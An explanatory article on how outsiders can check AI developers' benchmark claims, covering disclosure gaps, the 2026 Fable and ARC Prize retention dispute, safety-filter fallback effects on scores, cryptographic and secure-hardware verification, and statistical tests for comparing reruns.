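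Reports on models with downloadable weights often copy their comparison scores from elsewhere. Of the 40 reports that Türkoğlu examined, 22 copied some or all of these scores. Seven of the other 18 copied none and 11 gave no information about it, according to his report-by-report listing. Eight of the 40 reran every competitor under one set-up, and only 8 included any evaluation by a third party. Türkoğlu points out that copying is sometimes the only option, since a company cannot always run a rival's model, but readers need to know which scores are copies.

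Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random, in proportion to year, from 64 eligible papers linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of model code. The AI models that coded the reports had to support each entry with an exact quotation, and a script checked that the quotation existed. The two main coders agreed about copying in 82% of the reports, about reruns in 85% and about third-party tests in 93%. No human has checked whether the models interpreted the quotations correctly. The reports date from 2020 to 2026, so the counts mix current and older practice. The sample also omits 80 model designs with no linked paper, which are the least documented, and closed models such as Claude.

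### What the most detailed reports left out

In a smaller study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on the closed models o3 (OpenAI), Claude 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) with a checklist called STREAM. The checklist sets out what a developer should disclose about tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Much of it applies to any benchmark: the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the number of runs and the uncertainty.

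The study checked the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini reports against 23 criteria. At least one report fully met eight of them for at least one test, and another eight were met only in part. None of the reports met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, describing fully how the testers got the model to do its best, and saying in advance what result would have changed the conclusion. For any single test, the o3 and Claude 4 reports each met at most 11 criteria, counting those met only in part, and the Gemini report met at most five.

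Reed and colleagues give an example of what such gaps can hide. On a virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, the test's developer, later recommended asking for every correct answer, which is harder. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but a reader could not have known that it was too easy to show a difference between the two models.

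The judgements in the study are partly subjective. Two of the three authors usually scored each test separately, and then all three settled disagreements, but only one did the initial scoring for Gemini. They then invited the companies to object. All three had helped write STREAM. They chose reports among the most detailed of spring 2025, so typical reports of the time probably disclosed less. But three reports on one subject are weak evidence about disclosure in late 2026, and Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed.

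### The launches of September 2026

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI released Fable 5.1, Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra on September 1, 2 and 3, 2026. All three companies reported scores on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists the scores as 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 74.1% for Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark. It argues that they did not come from one controlled experiment and that the companies had published too little about their methods.

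The companies' own pages confirm the three figures. Muse Spark leads Astra by about one and a half tasks. Meta obtained its score at the "max" reasoning level, which was not part of the initial release, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not repeat the test on launch day. Meta's table also lists Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%, while OpenAI lists them at 73.7% and 72.7%. Meta seems to have rounded its competitors' scores to whole numbers, but not its own.

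Marie's best evidence is that the same model gets different scores in different companies' tables:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit) | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. According to their notes, Anthropic used a revised set of tasks with its own corrections to the set-up and grading, and OpenAI used a subset that works without internet access, so the gap between 75.4% and 70.2% is unsurprising. AutomationBench tests business workflows. Anthropic's figures come from a leaderboard with private tasks, and Meta does not say on its product page which tasks it used. Muse Spark's 49.6% in Meta's table should not be compared with Astra's 41.4% in OpenAI's, because Muse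 Spark is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, while Astra is far ahead of Opus 5 in OpenAI's. Looking for a model that appears in both tables is a quick way to spot scores that are not comparable.

Marie also noticed that OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row repeated four of Anthropic's numbers, including 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5. By September 5, the row showed 44.5% and 52.6% for those two models. The software company Vellum had recorded the same numbers as Marie, so OpenAI appears to have changed the row after publication, as it did with a FrontierMath score. The new figure for Fable 5 matches the benchmark's public leaderboard. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's own test, but its figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5 match the leaderboard. Anyone who relies on such a table should save a dated copy.

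Marie's complaint about missing methods applies more to Meta's product page than to Anthropic's system card, which gives the harness, number of trials and standard error for Terminal-Bench. However, Anthropic does not name its harness for DeepSWE.

### A record sheet

A reader can keep the seven items on one page and mark each as stated, inferable or missing. "Stated" means that the developer gives the information for this score or in a general note that covers it. "Inferable" means that the reader can work it out from the benchmark's rules, from arithmetic or from matching figures, and should write down how. This sheet covers the three DeepSWE scores:

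| Item | Anthropic, Fable 5.1: 67.4% | OpenAI, Astra: 74.1% | Meta, Muse Spark 1.3: 75.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Stated: final version | Stated, but API or research system unclear | Stated |
| Reasoning level | Stated: maximum | Missing: best of any level | Stated: maximum |
| Benchmark version | Stated: v1.1 | Stated: v1.1 | Stated: v1.1 |
| Questions run | Inferable: all 113 | Inferable: all 113, since OpenAI notes subsets elsewhere | Missing |
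| Attempts | Stated: average of five trials | Missing | Missing |
| Harness and tools | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Grader | Stated: hidden software tests | Inferable: the benchmark's tests | Inferable: the benchmark's tests |
| Error bars | Inferable: at most about 4 points | Inferable: about 4 points for one run | Inferable: about 4 points for one run |
| Competitors' scores | None given | Inferable for Fable 5.1: Anthropic's figure | Stated separately: public leaderboard |

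The Meta column is based on Meta's product page, except for the last entry, which Marie found in a separate methodology document. That document may fill other gaps, so an editor should check it before reporting that anything is missing.

According to Anthropic's column, Fable 5.1 at maximum effort solves 67.4% of DeepSWE v1.1's 113 tasks in a single attempt, averaged over five trials. That is nearly enough detail to test the claim, but a tester would still have to ask Anthropic which harness it used. For Astra, the tester would also need to know the reasoning level and the number of attempts.

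## What blocks an independent test, and what can partly replace it

An outsider with a complete record sheet knows which test to run, but may lack access to the model or the questions, or the money or time to run the test. Some claims also rest on evidence that the developer will not publish.

### Models that outsiders cannot reach

The simplest obstacle is that the model has not been released. OpenAI held o3 back for almost four months after announcing its FrontierMath score, and then released a different version. A developer can also release a model but keep it closed to most testers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted US organisations in September 2026. The document's launch table still includes a Mythos score. Outsiders cannot check that score by testing the public Fable 5.1, because Fable's safeguards interrupt some of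 the tasks.

Evaluators can also lose access to a model before they finish testing it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, withdrew it on the evening of June 12 and restored it on July 1 (Lutkus, 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*). An evaluator who had not finished within three days had to wait almost three weeks to continue.

### Private questions and ARC Prize's conditions

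Keeping questions private prevents outsiders from repeating the test. For example, only ARC Prize can run its semi-private tasks, so a third party who doubts one of its scores has to use the public tasks instead.

Testing a closed model can also expose a maintainer's private questions. The developer does not hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so the maintainer has to send the questions to the developer's servers. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* therefore requires every provider to agree to zero data retention. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway, which is partly why it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also turns off web search during tests because a search query could reveal a task. It keeps another, fully private set of questions for its competition. In the 2024 competition, ARC Prize gave entries no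 internet access, which protected the questions but excluded every closed model.

ARC Prize also limits which models it tests and how often. It requires a commercial provider to have revenue of more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with that many customers is under pressure to make its models good at more than one benchmark. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once and spends at most $10,000 per run. These limits save money and expose the tasks less often, but luck in a single run can raise or lower the published score.

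### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule that conflicted with ARC Prize's first condition. From June 9, it stored all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open those that automated systems have flagged, and a log records each time they do.

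ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under this rule, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission, but that assurance did not meet ARC Prize's condition, which is about storage, and stored tasks can leak even if nobody trains on them.

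Evaluators who did test Fable 5 met a second obstacle, automatic filters that checked each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, including the coding tool Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so an evaluator who did not search the logs would credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and the evaluator could then turn on fallback to Opus 4.8 or mark the question as failed.

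### "Pure" and "practical" scores

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two approaches to scoring. A "pure" evaluation is meant to measure Fable 5 without any help from Opus 4.8. A "practical" evaluation measures what a user receives, including refusals and fallback answers.

An evaluator can keep Opus 4.8's answers out of Fable 5's score in two ways, which can give very different results. The evaluator can count each refusal as a failure, which gives the share of all questions that Fable 5 solved by itself, or drop the refused questions, which gives its accuracy on the rest. Vals AI, a company that tests models on public and private benchmarks, published one set of scores with fallback to Opus 4.8 and another with refusals counted as failures. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone.

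| Test | With fallback answers | Refusals counted as failures | Only what Fable 5 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | Not given |
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 89–100%, by calculation |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | Not given | 22.8% |

On GPQA Diamond, the choice of rule moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The range in the last column follows from the other two figures, if both come from the same runs. They differ by 37.6 points, which is the share of questions (about 74 of 198) that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. Fable 5 got 55.6% right itself, so it refused at most 44.4%. If it refused 37.6%, it was right on 89% of the questions it answered (55.56/62.38), and if it refused 44.4%, it was right on all of them. The 94th place therefore reflects how often the filters intervened and is very weak evidence of how much science the model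 knows.

The overall Vals Index hardly changed, because few of its tasks triggered the filters. The Agents' Last Exam figures are slightly inconsistent. Its makers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and that the success rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. Combining these with the 22.8% in the table would give 21.0%, not 22.0%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently. The difference matters little for Fable 5's ranking, because GPT-5.5 scored higher both on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone (23.8%) and overall (24.0%).

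Artificial Analysis (2026) published scores for Fable 5 only with fallback to Opus 4.8. Fallback occurred on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, whereas Anthropic had said to expect it in fewer than 5% of sessions. These figures are compatible because the index contains more advanced science than ordinary use does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, Fable 5 scored 53% with fallback on 9% of the questions, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8 alone. Opus 4.8 answered the diverted questions in both cases, so essentially the whole lead must come from the other 91%. In a comparison with another company's model, however, fallback could help or hurt Fable 5's relative score.

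A buyer needs the practical score, while someone studying the model's capabilities needs a pure one. The practical score should also be dated, because Anthropic can adjust the filters without changing the model. By September, Fable 5's biology filters fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than they had at launch.

Anthropic's own comparisons can score two models under different rules. In its launch table for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 scores 17.1% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.1 scores 31.4%. According to the note under the table, Fable 5 got zero on any task that triggered the safeguards, while an Opus model would have completed such a task for Fable 5.1. Some of the 14-point improvement may therefore come from the difference in scoring. Anthropic does not say how many tasks this affected.

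### How the retention dispute ended

Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule under pressure from business customers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that companies such as Microsoft had restricted internal use of the models, and that OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data. At the start of September, Anthropic announced a similar system, in which customers store the monitoring data on infrastructure they control. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists "ARC" among the groups it consulted. This is the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include security chiefs of large US banks and which is unrelated to ARC Prize's benchmark.

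According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes the November release Fable 5.2, 30-day data retention is still the default. The zero-retention option is temporary and covers eligible customers' "own internal business applications", which may not include running a benchmark and publishing the score.

ARC Prize now has scores for all three Fable models. Its *Results* table lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and Fable 5.1 at 97.5% and 90.0%. Neither has a score on ARC-AGI-3. Fable 5.2 has scores on all three benchmarks, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. The table does not give the retention terms or the test dates. Since ARC Prize's policy requires zero retention from every provider, Anthropic probably agreed to it at some point, but neither organisation appears to have announced a settlement.

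The two blank entries do not prove that the dispute continued until November, because Claude Opus 5.5 also lacks an ARC-AGI-3 score and Anthropic does not list that model among those under the retention rule. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a score of around 20% on ARC-AGI-3 for "Fable-class" models and attributes it to ARC Prize. But more than a month later, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published result, so an editor should not enter the 20% as a verified score for Fable 5.

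### Runs that cost too much

ARC-AGI-3 is expensive to run because a model must play each game move by move. On June 1, 2026, ARC Prize reported in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* that Opus 4.8 had gone over the $10,000 limit on 55 semi-private games, for a record score of 1.5%. ARC Prize planned to set a fixed maximum per game. But three months later, all twelve of GPT-6 Astra's published runs went over the limit, at a combined cost of about $359,000.

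ARC Prize's policy still caps each semi-private run at $10,000, and its report on Astra doesn't explain why the published costs are higher. ARC Prize calculates costs at retail prices and accepts free credits from developers, so it may have paid less than the published amounts, but it has not said that this is the reason. The published costs are a safer basis for a test budget than the cap.

Lower reasoning effort does not always save money, because a model that reasons less may need many more moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra's cheapest run was at maximum effort, at $26,098, and its most expensive was with no reasoning.

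High costs also keep outdated scores in place. In the same June announcement, ARC Prize changed its standard instructions for models but decided not to retest the six it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Those six scores come from slightly different test conditions than the later ones. Other benchmarks are much cheaper to run. Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 running Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, more than for any other model it had tested.

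### Too little time before the launch

Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24, 2026, and ARC Prize published the model's scores under the same date. It had tested the model at two effort levels on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but only at "High" on ARC-AGI-3, where the model scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the missing level to a short testing window. ARC Prize promises in its policy to give such a notice whenever it leaves out a level.

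The missing Max score could be higher. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 scored 88.3% at High and 90.4% at Max, and Astra gained about 8 points between the same two levels on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. But more effort does not always help, so an editor should not add points to the 30.2%. The entry should record it as a High-effort score and list Max as untested. A gap caused by a launch deadline can also become permanent. In late November, four months after Opus 5 became available, ARC Prize's results still listed only its High score of 30.16%.

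### Confidential evidence and the auditor who reads it

Testing some claims requires the developer's internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, examines how quickly the company's models are improving, which no public benchmark covers. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

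Such a report shows that someone outside the company saw the evidence and found that it supported the conclusion. Readers cannot check the reasoning themselves, and they do not know whether the company showed the auditor everything relevant, so they have to judge whether to trust the auditor. METR relies on AI companies for access but not for money. It has also contradicted Anthropic in public, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

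An auditor could check a benchmark score in the same way, by reading the logs of the developer's runs, counting the attempts, confirming the settings and seeing whether the announced score was the first result or the best of many. The auditor could do this for an unreleased model and without publishing any questions. A useful report would state which records the auditor saw, what the company removed and whether the auditor thought the removals affected the conclusion.

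### Running the public questions

When outsiders can't access the real test, they can often run the model on the benchmark's public questions, although the model may have seen those in training.

ARC Prize has a rule for comparing public and semi-private scores. Before it verifies an open-source entry from its community leaderboard, it runs the entry on the semi-private tasks and checks whether the two scores are close enough:

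| Benchmark | Difficulty | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public tasks are easier | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Closely matched | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Public tasks are harder | 15 points |

The direction of the difference matters too. An ARC-AGI-3 entry that scored 50% on the public tasks and 40% on the semi-private ones would pass, but it should still be questioned, because the semi-private score should be the higher of the two.

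In 2024, icecuber scored 39% on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks but only 17% on the semi-private ones. Under today's rule, that drop would have disqualified it, while Ryan Greenblatt's entry would have passed because its two scores were almost equal. ARC Prize tested three ordinary language models at the same time, and they also did worse on the semi-private tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21% to 14%, GPT-4o from 9% to 5% and Gemini 1.5 from 8% to 4.5%. These models lost between a third and almost half of their scores, while icecuber lost 56%, so much of icecuber's drop may have had the same causes. ARC Prize suggested small samples, uneven difficulty, test questions in the training data and tuning to the public tasks, but it could not say which had mattered.

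A fixed band can miss a large relative drop when scores are low. GPT-4o lost almost half its score and would still pass easily, because the difference was only 4 points. At low scores, the ratio of the two numbers is more informative than the difference.

Another way to look for tuning is to run a similar private test that the developer has probably not targeted. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games maintained by Guanghan Ning, which put it in a statistical tie with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on puzzles of a familiar type. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results did not rule out a broader gain in reasoning, and that judging this would take detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks. Witness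 provides a second measurement of the ability, but it cannot identify what Anthropic trained on, so it does not explain the ARC-AGI-3 result.

### Holding back the answers, and publishing the transcripts

A maintainer can also give the developer the questions to run but withhold the answers, as Epoch AI did with part of FrontierMath. This protects the solutions and the grading, but the developer could still have someone solve the problems, as Romer pointed out, or run the model many times and submit the best attempt. The maintainer can limit repeated runs by releasing the questions shortly before a deadline and accepting only one submission.

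Transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, can show whether it solved a task by reasoning or by a shortcut. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Both models scored below 1%, so readers could have learned almost nothing from the scores alone about where the models went wrong.

For some benchmarks a transcript also allows a partial check of the score. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same result. Anyone can replay the published moves for a public game and see whether they win. This confirms that the moves earn the score, but it doesn't prove that the named model chose them without help or that the developer didn't discard earlier, worse runs. Transcripts of private tasks are harder to use, because publishing them would reveal the tasks.

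### Access before release

Early access lets an outside evaluator measure a model before the public can use it. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 this way and published its results on launch day. Early access is the most direct of these substitutes because the developer doesn't control the questions or the grading.

The developer still decides who gets access and for how long, as the Opus 5 test shows. It may also change the model between the early test and the release. An evaluator can check for this cheaply by repeating a sample of the questions on the public version. If the model scored 80% on the full set before release and 60% on a random 100 of the same questions afterward, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance, and a full rerun would be worth the money.

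### Cryptographic proof

All these substitutes require the reader to trust a person or an organisation at some point. Cryptography can replace part of that trust with a calculation that anyone can check. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, described how a developer could prove a benchmark score without publishing the model's weights. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it does not reveal the computation's secret inputs. The procedure works roughly as follows:

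1. The developer rounds the weights to a fixed precision and rewrites the model as a long series of additions and multiplications.
2. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights, and in practice nobody can find different weights with the same fingerprint.
3. It runs the model on each benchmark question and generates a proof that the weights with this fingerprint produce this answer.
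4. An outsider checks the proofs, confirms that they all use the same fingerprint, grades the answers and calculates the score.
5. A customer can later ask for a proof with an ordinary answer. If the fingerprint matches, the customer is using the model that took the test.

Let *W* be the secret weights, *H* the fingerprint function and *f* the model. For each question *x*ᵢ and answer *y*ᵢ, the developer proves that it knows some *W* for which *H*(*W*) equals the published fingerprint and *f*(*W*, *x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ. The outsider learns that both conditions hold and nothing else about *W*.

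The fifth step would have helped in the o3 dispute by showing at once that the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested. But the proof would not have solved ARC Prize's problem with Fable 5, because the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them. A maintainer could publish only a fingerprint of the questions, which would hide them from the public but not from the developer. The proof also doesn't show whether the model had trained on the questions or whether the developer discarded other runs. It covers any tools the model uses only if they are part of the computation.

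The main practical obstacle is the computation needed for the proofs. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small networks. *zkLLM* (2024), by Sun, Li and Zhang, extended to language models with up to 13 billion weights, proving one pass through such a model in under 15 minutes with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per question, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would take about 50 hours. That is feasible, but leading models are far larger and may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before answering a hard problem. No leading developer appears to have published such a proof with a launch score.

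### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed running benchmarks inside one, so that a developer and an evaluator who do not trust each other can both keep their secrets:

1. The two sides agree on the program that will load the model, ask the questions and grade the answers. Both can inspect its code.
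2. The enclave starts the program, and the chip signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint. The signing key comes from the hardware's manufacturer or operator. This step is called attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and the fingerprint. If they are correct, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
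4. The program runs the test and releases the score, with a signed record that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the code.

This arrangement hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, so it would meet ARC Prize's condition without a promise about data retention. The program must release only the score, because full answers could reveal the questions. As with the cryptographic proof, the result applies to one set of weights, so customers need a further check that they are getting the same model. If the score is meant to describe the product, safety filters and fallback models would also have to run inside the enclave.

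Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with downloadable weights. Secure hardware uses far less computation than a zkSNARK because the model runs almost normally. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and that the slowdown almost disappeared for larger models and longer texts.

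In return, both sides have to trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker could use such keys to forge an attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre. A benchmark maintainer would therefore do better to insist on a computer run by a third party, but the developer would then have to send its most valuable weights to a machine it does not control.

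## Testing whether a rerun agrees with the reported score

An outsider who reruns a developer's test will rarely get exactly the same number, even with the same model, questions and settings. The evaluator has to judge whether the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. The size of gap to expect from chance depends on the number of questions, whether both sides used the same ones, and how many times each side ran the test.

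### The formulas

The standard error of a single run, with a proportion *p* of *n* questions correct, is again

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

To compare two scores, let *r* be the reported score and *e* the evaluator's score, with standard errors SEᵣ and SEₑ. If the two sides used different questions, the test statistic is

*z* = (*r* − *e*)/√(SEᵣ² + SEₑ²)

so *z* is the gap measured in standard errors. If there is no real difference, chance pushes *z* beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other only 5% of the time. By convention, a gap that large is statistically significant. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

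Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives both formulas and divides the chance in a score into two parts. Let *x*ᵢ be the probability that the model answers question *i* correctly. Var(*x*), the variance of these probabilities across questions, reflects the choice of questions. The other part, *v*, is the average of *x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ), and it comes from the model's inconsistency on a single question. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to *v*. A question that it gets right half the time adds the most. If an evaluator averages *K* runs, then

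SE² = (Var(*x*) + *v*/*K*)/*n*

With one run this reduces to the first formula, because Var(*x*) + *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). Only more questions can reduce both parts.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight models

Epoch AI used Miller's method to compare reported scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, with its own results. For each of eight developers, it chose the best-performing model it had already tested. The models came out between 2023 and 2025.

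| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

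Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company endorsed. The table therefore contains seven developer-reported scores, not eight.

Epoch AI simplified the test by treating its own score as the true average and dividing each gap only by its own standard error. For GPT-5, this gives (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2 = 0.55, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time. No p-value in the table is below 0.32. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. It also found no sign that they had inflated these scores by majority voting.

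### What the test could have missed

A test with a standard error of 2.2 points can't reliably detect small overstatements. At the usual 5% significance level, a real gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) for the test to detect it 80% of the time. For GPT-5 that is 6.2 points. If OpenAI had overstated the score by 3 points, the test would have found a significant difference only about 28% of the time.

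The individual tests also do not account for the direction of the gaps. Without Mistral, six of the seven reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points in the developers' favour. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, at least six of the seven reported scores would be higher one time in 16. This hints at a small overstatement, but seven models are too few to establish one.

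*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, made a larger comparison and found a bigger difference. Across 194 pairs of developer-reported and independent scores on 15 benchmarks, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), too large an average gap to be explained by chance. However, if the pairs were independent, an interval that wide implies that individual gaps typically differed from the average by about 11 points. Chance alone would not spread them so widely on a benchmark the size of GPQA Diamond, so many pairs probably compared different set-ups.

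The project's methods page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, also reports an audit that found 27 methodological issues, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models and arbitrary thresholds for outliers. The page describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. The study is reasonable evidence that published developer scores tend to be higher than independent ones, but the 5-point average doesn't measure how much developers exaggerate.

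### Testing for agreement

Epoch AI's test asks whether there is evidence of a difference. A lack of such evidence does not show that two scores agree, since a small enough test would never find a difference between anything. To show agreement, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, explains for a related problem, checking whether a compressed model performs as well as the original. The usual version works as follows:

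1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin *m*, the largest gap that would not matter in practice.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the true gap, which is the observed gap ± 1.645 standard errors.
3. If the whole interval lies between −*m* and +*m*, conclude that the scores agree to within *m* points.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the true gap is below +*m* and the other whether it is above −*m*.

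A margin of 3 points would be reasonable for a launch score. The noise of a few points that OpenAI described to Forlini included changes of harness and model checkpoint as well as chance. With Epoch AI's standard error, the interval for GPT-5 is 1.2 ± 3.6, or −2.4 to 4.8 points, so GPT-5 fails at a margin of 3 points and only just passes at 5. Grok 4 and Qwen 3 also pass at 5 points, but none of the eight models passes at 3. For the other five, Epoch AI's figures show neither a difference nor agreement to within 5 points.

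Such inconclusive results are common. Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and in 1,207 of them the data were insufficient to show either a difference or agreement to within 2 points. Singh also audited 16 public claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None had a margin set in advance, so readers had no standard for judging them.

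### Both sides used the same questions

A less obvious problem is that Epoch AI's standard error includes the chance that another set of questions would have been easier or harder for GPT-5, even though OpenAI and Epoch AI tested it on the same 198 questions. If those questions happen to suit GPT-5, they raise both scores equally and don't change the gap between them.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that when the same model answers the same questions twice, the between-question part of the gap's variance is exactly zero. Only the run-to-run part remains. If the developer averaged *K*ᵣ runs and the evaluator averaged *K*ₑ, the standard error of the gap is

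SE(gap) = √((*v*/*n*)(1/*K*ᵣ + 1/*K*ₑ))

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all questions of that kind. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows that on GPQA Diamond the simplest standard error gives much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than a valid method does. An evaluator checking a reported score needs benchmark accuracy, because the developer's claim is about the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Using the wider intervals makes the test too lenient, so the evaluator can mistake a real discrepancy for noise.

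#### GPT-5 reworked

Epoch AI's table doesn't give the number of runs, but Epoch AI usually runs GPQA Diamond 16 times. Suppose that it did so for GPT-5 and that OpenAI ran the test once. The run-to-run error can then be worked out from the published figures:

1. A single run with a score of 84.5% has a variance of 0.845 × 0.155/198, or 6.6 in squared percentage points.
2. Epoch AI's standard error of 2.2 corresponds to a variance of 4.8.
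3. Averaging 16 runs removes 15/16 of the run-to-run variance, so the difference of 1.8 is 15/16 of the total. The run-to-run variance of one run is therefore 1.9, and its standard error is about 1.4 points.
4. For one run against an average of 16, the standard error of the gap is √(1.9 × (1 + 1/16)), which is also about 1.4.
5. The gap of 1.2 points gives *z* = 0.85.

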